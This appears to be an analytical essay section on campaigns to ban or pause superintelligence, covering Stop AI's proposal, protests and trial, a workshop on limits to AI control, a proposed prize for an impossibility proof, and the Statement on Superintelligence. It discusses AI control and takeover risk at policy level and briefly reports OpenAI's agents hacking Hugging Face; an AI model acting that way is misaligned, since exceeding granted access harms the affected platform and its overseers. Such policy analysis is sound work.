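Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, does ask for a permanent ban on AGI. In its written proposal, the group argues that it is "impossible to have experimental evidence showing AGI/ASI will stay safe forever", so people should never build it. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

The premise is true, but it isn't specific to AI or computability. No experiment can show that a bridge will stand forever either. The argument reaches a permanent ban by also assuming that people need a guarantee of permanent safety. If strong evidence of safety were enough, the argument would support a ban only until somebody had that evidence.

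Stop AI also wants the United States to set up a federal agency to protect people from AI. It says the agency's members "must believe the AI Control Problem is impossible to solve", because it fears that otherwise they won't take the steps needed for a permanent ban. This requirement would protect the agency from wishful thinking and industry pressure, but it would also disqualify any official who changed their mind because of a new discovery.

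Stop AI wants governments to destroy every model at or above the level of GPT-4, starting with those trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. It would then lower the limit for neural networks to $10^{12}$ operations. The group compares this to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But Watson could perform 80 trillion operations per second, and the limit is a total for all of training, so Watson would reach it in an eightieth of a second. The ban would therefore cover almost every neural network in use. Stop AI accepts that infrastructure might collapse as a result, and considers this better than extinction.

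Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training above $10^{24}$ operations and monitor it above $10^{22}$. They would leave smaller projects alone and let people keep using existing models. Their $10^{24}$ limit is stricter than Stop AI's first limit, but a trillion times as high as its second.

Remmelt Ellen has defended Stop AI's case in online discussions with the argument from substrate-needs convergence. Ellen argues that selection among machines would lead to extinction whatever an AGI wanted. The argument in the proposal is instead about what an AGI might come to want.

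One sympathizer told Ellen that he respected the protesters but strongly wished they wouldn't tie Stop AI to the claim that extinction is more than 99% likely. He said that even the group's natural supporters in PauseAI, a larger campaign, would then have to say they broadly agree with Stop AI but don't think extinction is certain. A critic in the same discussion doubted that anyone could reach 99% confidence from an argument about evolution, since people can change the incentives that AI systems face. Ellen replied that anyone who can find no fault in the premises or the logic should accept the conclusion, however extreme it sounds.

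That is right about logic, but people can be unsure of a premise even if they see no fault in it. In Petillo's version of the argument, six of the nine steps are empirical or unproven. Someone who is 95% confident in each of the six, with independent doubts about them, should be about 74% confident in the conclusion. To reach 99% by this argument alone, they would need to be about 99.8% confident in each of the six.

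MIRI considers a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and a 74% chance would still be an overwhelming reason not to build self-sufficient machines. Claiming a higher probability therefore adds almost nothing to the case for a ban, and it forces potential allies to explain why they disagree.

### What happened to the group

According to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), Stop AI grew out of a meeting between two activists, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, who met through PauseAI. Both wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI doesn't allow. On 22 February 2025, members of the new group chained shut the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it.

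Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 during internal disputes, and in September he began a 30-day hunger strike on his own outside Anthropic's offices. That autumn the group elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko. Stop AI had carried a banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All", but Hall began to move the group away from talking only about extinction. He said that when people get too scared, "they just kind of shut down". By November the disagreement about how much certainty to claim had divided the group itself. As Morgan tells it, Kirchner was frustrated by the softer message and stormed out of a planning session that month.

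The same month, an investigator walked onto a stage in San Francisco and served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena to appear at the protesters' trial. Stop AI said that, for the first time in history, a jury of ordinary people would be asked about the threat of extinction.

In June 2026 a jury convicted one of the protesters, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. The judge later dismissed the interference charge over free speech concerns, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days, of which she had to serve seven, and went to jail on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* describes her as probably the first person jailed for a protest against AI.

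Kaufmyn argued that the blockade was necessary to prevent a catastrophe, and the jury rejected this defence. We can't tell from the verdict what the jurors thought about AI. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the police had told the protesters they could continue on a public sidewalk a few feet away, so a juror could have feared extinction and still thought that chaining the door was unnecessary.

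Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for the defence. According to IBTimes UK, he argued that companies should have to give rigorous safety guarantees if they continue to develop more capable AI. Setting this very demanding condition is different from claiming that nobody could ever meet it.

Stop AI has since begun to direct its protests at San Francisco's City Hall, where about 20 people gathered after Kaufmyn's sentencing. It plans to get 3.5% of the population, or about 12 million people in the United States, to take part in peaceful protest. It takes the 3.5% figure from research on campaigns against governments. To attract that many supporters, it must avoid putting off people who think extinction is likely but not certain.

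Most of the wider movement has avoided breaking the law. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, describes a gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures. This gap need not be hypocrisy, since someone worried about extinction may still believe that blockades do more to lose public support than to stop AI.

### The search for a better theorem

Ellen also helped organize a three-day meeting of researchers at the University of Louisville in June 2025, with a more open-minded aim than Stop AI's proposal. HorizonOmega's announcement, *Limits to Control Workshop*, describes the idea that people can keep enough control over AI as "a hypothesis, calling for serious investigation". Yampolskiy, Landry and Sandberg were on the list of participants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered a grant.

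The programme included toy models of control, a logical framework for alignment, and a session by Petillo on how to communicate the arguments. Sandberg gave a talk on theoretical limits, subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?", to an audience that included the best-known collector of such limits.

One of the workshop's aims was to find viable directions for control research by establishing where control is impossible. Hunt overlooks this use of impossibility results. The containment theorem, for instance, shows that no exact checker can work for all programs, so researchers should work on conservative checkers instead. Such a result improves safety research and is no reason to abandon it.

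Before the workshop, a reader asked whether it would discuss AI systems that want people to control them. An organizer replied that the planned talks were more about an AI's environment than about the AI itself, and that he wouldn't feel safe if his control depended on the AI's cooperation. That is sensible for an engineer, but a theorem that assumes the AI doesn't cooperate would leave open whether people could build one that does.

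The LessWrong post *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The post argues that if they had found that it could, governments would have had a clear reason to secure the world's uranium and punish anyone who enriched it. A clear proof that alignment is impossible could similarly give regulators much more power over companies and states. The author later agreed that the prize should also go to a proof that alignment is possible.

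The author imagined a conversation to show how a proof would change the debate. In it, a senator tells a chief executive that nobody will ever be able to guarantee human control, and asks whether the company is working to replace humanity. One commenter wrote that the executive would reply that the proof depends on assumptions that don't apply to the company's system. The author accepted that this was a problem and planned to revise the proposal by working backwards from the imagined conversation.

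If the proof resembled the halting problem, the executive's answer would be a good one because, as another commenter pointed out, people only need one aligned AI. A useful theorem would have to establish the much stronger claim that nobody can prove any AGI safe. Even then, a company could say it was 99.9% certain its system was safe and launch it without a proof.

The same commenter pointed out that if people could persuade the world never to launch an AGI without a mathematical proof of safety, they would already have won most of the political battle. This is a serious problem for the prize, because the theorem would only stop a company that already accepted the need for a guarantee, and the campaign would first have to persuade companies of that need by other means.

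The comparison with the atmosphere also suggests a different kind of result. The physicists used measured properties of air to work out whether a particular reaction would spread, rather than proving a theorem about all possible bombs and atmospheres. A similar calculation for AI would start from facts about the systems companies are building, and would be harder for the executive to dismiss. One commenter expected any such result to look more like a climate model, which people can dispute, than like the calculation about the atmosphere.

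### Campaigns that argue from risk

Other campaigns make claims about current AI and leave open whether anyone could ever control a superintelligence. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that one protester at a November 2026 march organized by PauseAI's British branch called for an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems until people can do it safely. A month earlier, activists outside OpenAI's headquarters joined a national protest under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), they wanted a freeze on rapid development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress.

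Scher and colleagues quote a passage from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that predicts extinction if somebody builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything remotely like the present understanding of AI. This prediction is conditional, although the book's title sounds like an impossibility claim. It is consistent with Yudkowsky's warning against declaring safe AI impossible.

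Because of this qualification, critics could answer the book's claim with a new training method, or a much better understanding of neural networks, that leads to AI the claim no longer covers. They couldn't answer a theorem about all programs this way, because it would apply to future techniques too. The book's prediction is still extreme, but people can test parts of it against evidence about how current models behave.

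In July 2026 more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". IBTimes UK, citing *The Guardian*, reports that they warned of a "real risk" that AI's capabilities could accelerate beyond humanity's ability to understand or control them. The warning is about speed, so someone could sign it while believing that researchers will learn to control advanced AI given enough time, as many people who work on safety at these companies presumably do.

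### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted in Scher et al.).

More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed the call to end the pursuit of superintelligence when it appeared, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, the Vatican's AI expert Paolo Benanti, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Tens of thousands more people soon signed.

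People with opposite views about the theorems can support this wording. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, thinks developers could prove that powerful AI is safe. His colleague Aguirre has called superhuman AI "inherently uncontrollable", but he also writes that humanity may eventually choose to build more powerful and independent systems, once it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely.

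The prohibition will be permanent if control is impossible, because scientists who don't deceive themselves will never reach the required consensus. If control is only unproven, the prohibition can end when somebody finds a method that works. Supporters don't have to agree on which is true. The table compares this prohibition with an unconditional one, assuming that the public would support superintelligence if scientists called it safe.

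| Situation | Conditional ban | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| Control is possible, and researchers show it | Ends, and people gain the benefits | Continues, and people lose the benefits |
| Control is possible, but nobody can show it | Continues | Continues |
| Control is impossible, and scientists recognize this | Continues | Continues |
| Control is impossible, but scientists wrongly agree that it is possible | Ends, perhaps in catastrophe | Continues |

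The last row contains the best argument for a permanent ban. Companies would have a strong financial interest in persuading scientists that the condition had been met, and they would need to succeed only once. If there were a 5% chance of a false consensus in each decade, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 40%.

A permanent ban would offer less protection than its name suggests, because governments can repeal any law. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment and repealed the ban less than 14 years after it took effect. If most scientists believed that superintelligence was safe, a permanent ban on it would probably not last long either. Requiring strong evidence of safety, judged by people independent of the companies, might do more to prevent a mistake than calling the ban permanent.

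The condition also hides a disagreement about what "safely and controllably" means. If it means a 100% guarantee, Brcic and Yampolskiy have good reason to say that nobody can ever provide one, which would make the ban permanent. If it means a very low risk, the ban can end, but its supporters would have to agree on a number. Tegmark might accept a proof based on a good model of the world, while Ellen would reject it. The coalition can postpone this argument until someone can seriously claim to have met either standard.

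### What a coalition gains and loses

A conditional ban also appeals to people who don't worry about AI taking over. Scher and colleagues note that a halt would reduce other dangers, including mass unemployment, misuse and conflict between states. A trade unionist worried about jobs can support the ban without an opinion on the halting problem. If the campaign's stated reason were that controlling AI is mathematically impossible, these supporters would have to defend a claim they may not understand or believe.

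For governments, though, a theorem could have an advantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so each country has a reason to keep going. In an imagined conversation in the prize proposal, an adviser tells China's leader, Xi Jinping, that the Communist Party wouldn't control a superintelligence and would eventually lose power to it. A government that believed this would see nothing to gain from winning the race or cheating on an agreement.

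However, a government could reach this conclusion without believing that control is impossible. Suppose it thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning the race would be good, and staying out would be neither good nor bad. It should then take part only if it is more than 90% confident that it could keep control. Good evidence that control is difficult could be enough to change its mind.

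Theorems also appeal to campaigners because a valid proof stays valid, whereas forecasts about AI go out of date and experts disagree about the size of the risk. An impossibility proof seems to refute the common reply that researchers will solve the problem in time. Someone who believes that control is impossible in principle won't be reassured by a company's latest safety measures.

It isn't clear that the public needs impossibility results to be persuaded. In a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which Stop AI cites, 63% of Americans said that regulators should actively try to prevent superintelligence. Events also seem to move people. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that about 100 people a week volunteered for PauseAI after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, twice as many as before. The number rose to 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that superintelligence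 could kill everyone. These volunteers came forward without a theorem, though PauseAI was also holding protests in several cities that week, and nobody has compared the effect of such news with that of a theorem.

Citing a theorem hurts a campaign when somebody shows that the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose that the citation wins ten supporters, but a public refutation would lose those ten and 20 others who had joined for different reasons. The theorem is then worth citing only if the chance of a refutation is below one in three. These numbers are invented, but a refutation is likely for any campaign that repeats the headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, because the theorem doesn't support that headline.

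A refutation of the impossibility argument could also do harm beyond the campaign. Companies could cite it as evidence that their systems are safe, although it would not show that. A claim about all possible AI is unusually easy to discredit, because if one developer proved an important safety property of one capable system, many people would conclude that the campaigners had been wrong about everything, even if every other system remained as dangerous as before.

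Campaigners can avoid most of this problem by claiming only what the theorems prove. For example, they could say that no general test can sort all AI systems into safe and unsafe, so each developer should have to show that its own system is safe. The executive in the imagined hearing couldn't just say that the assumptions don't apply to his company, because the senator would ask him for the evidence.
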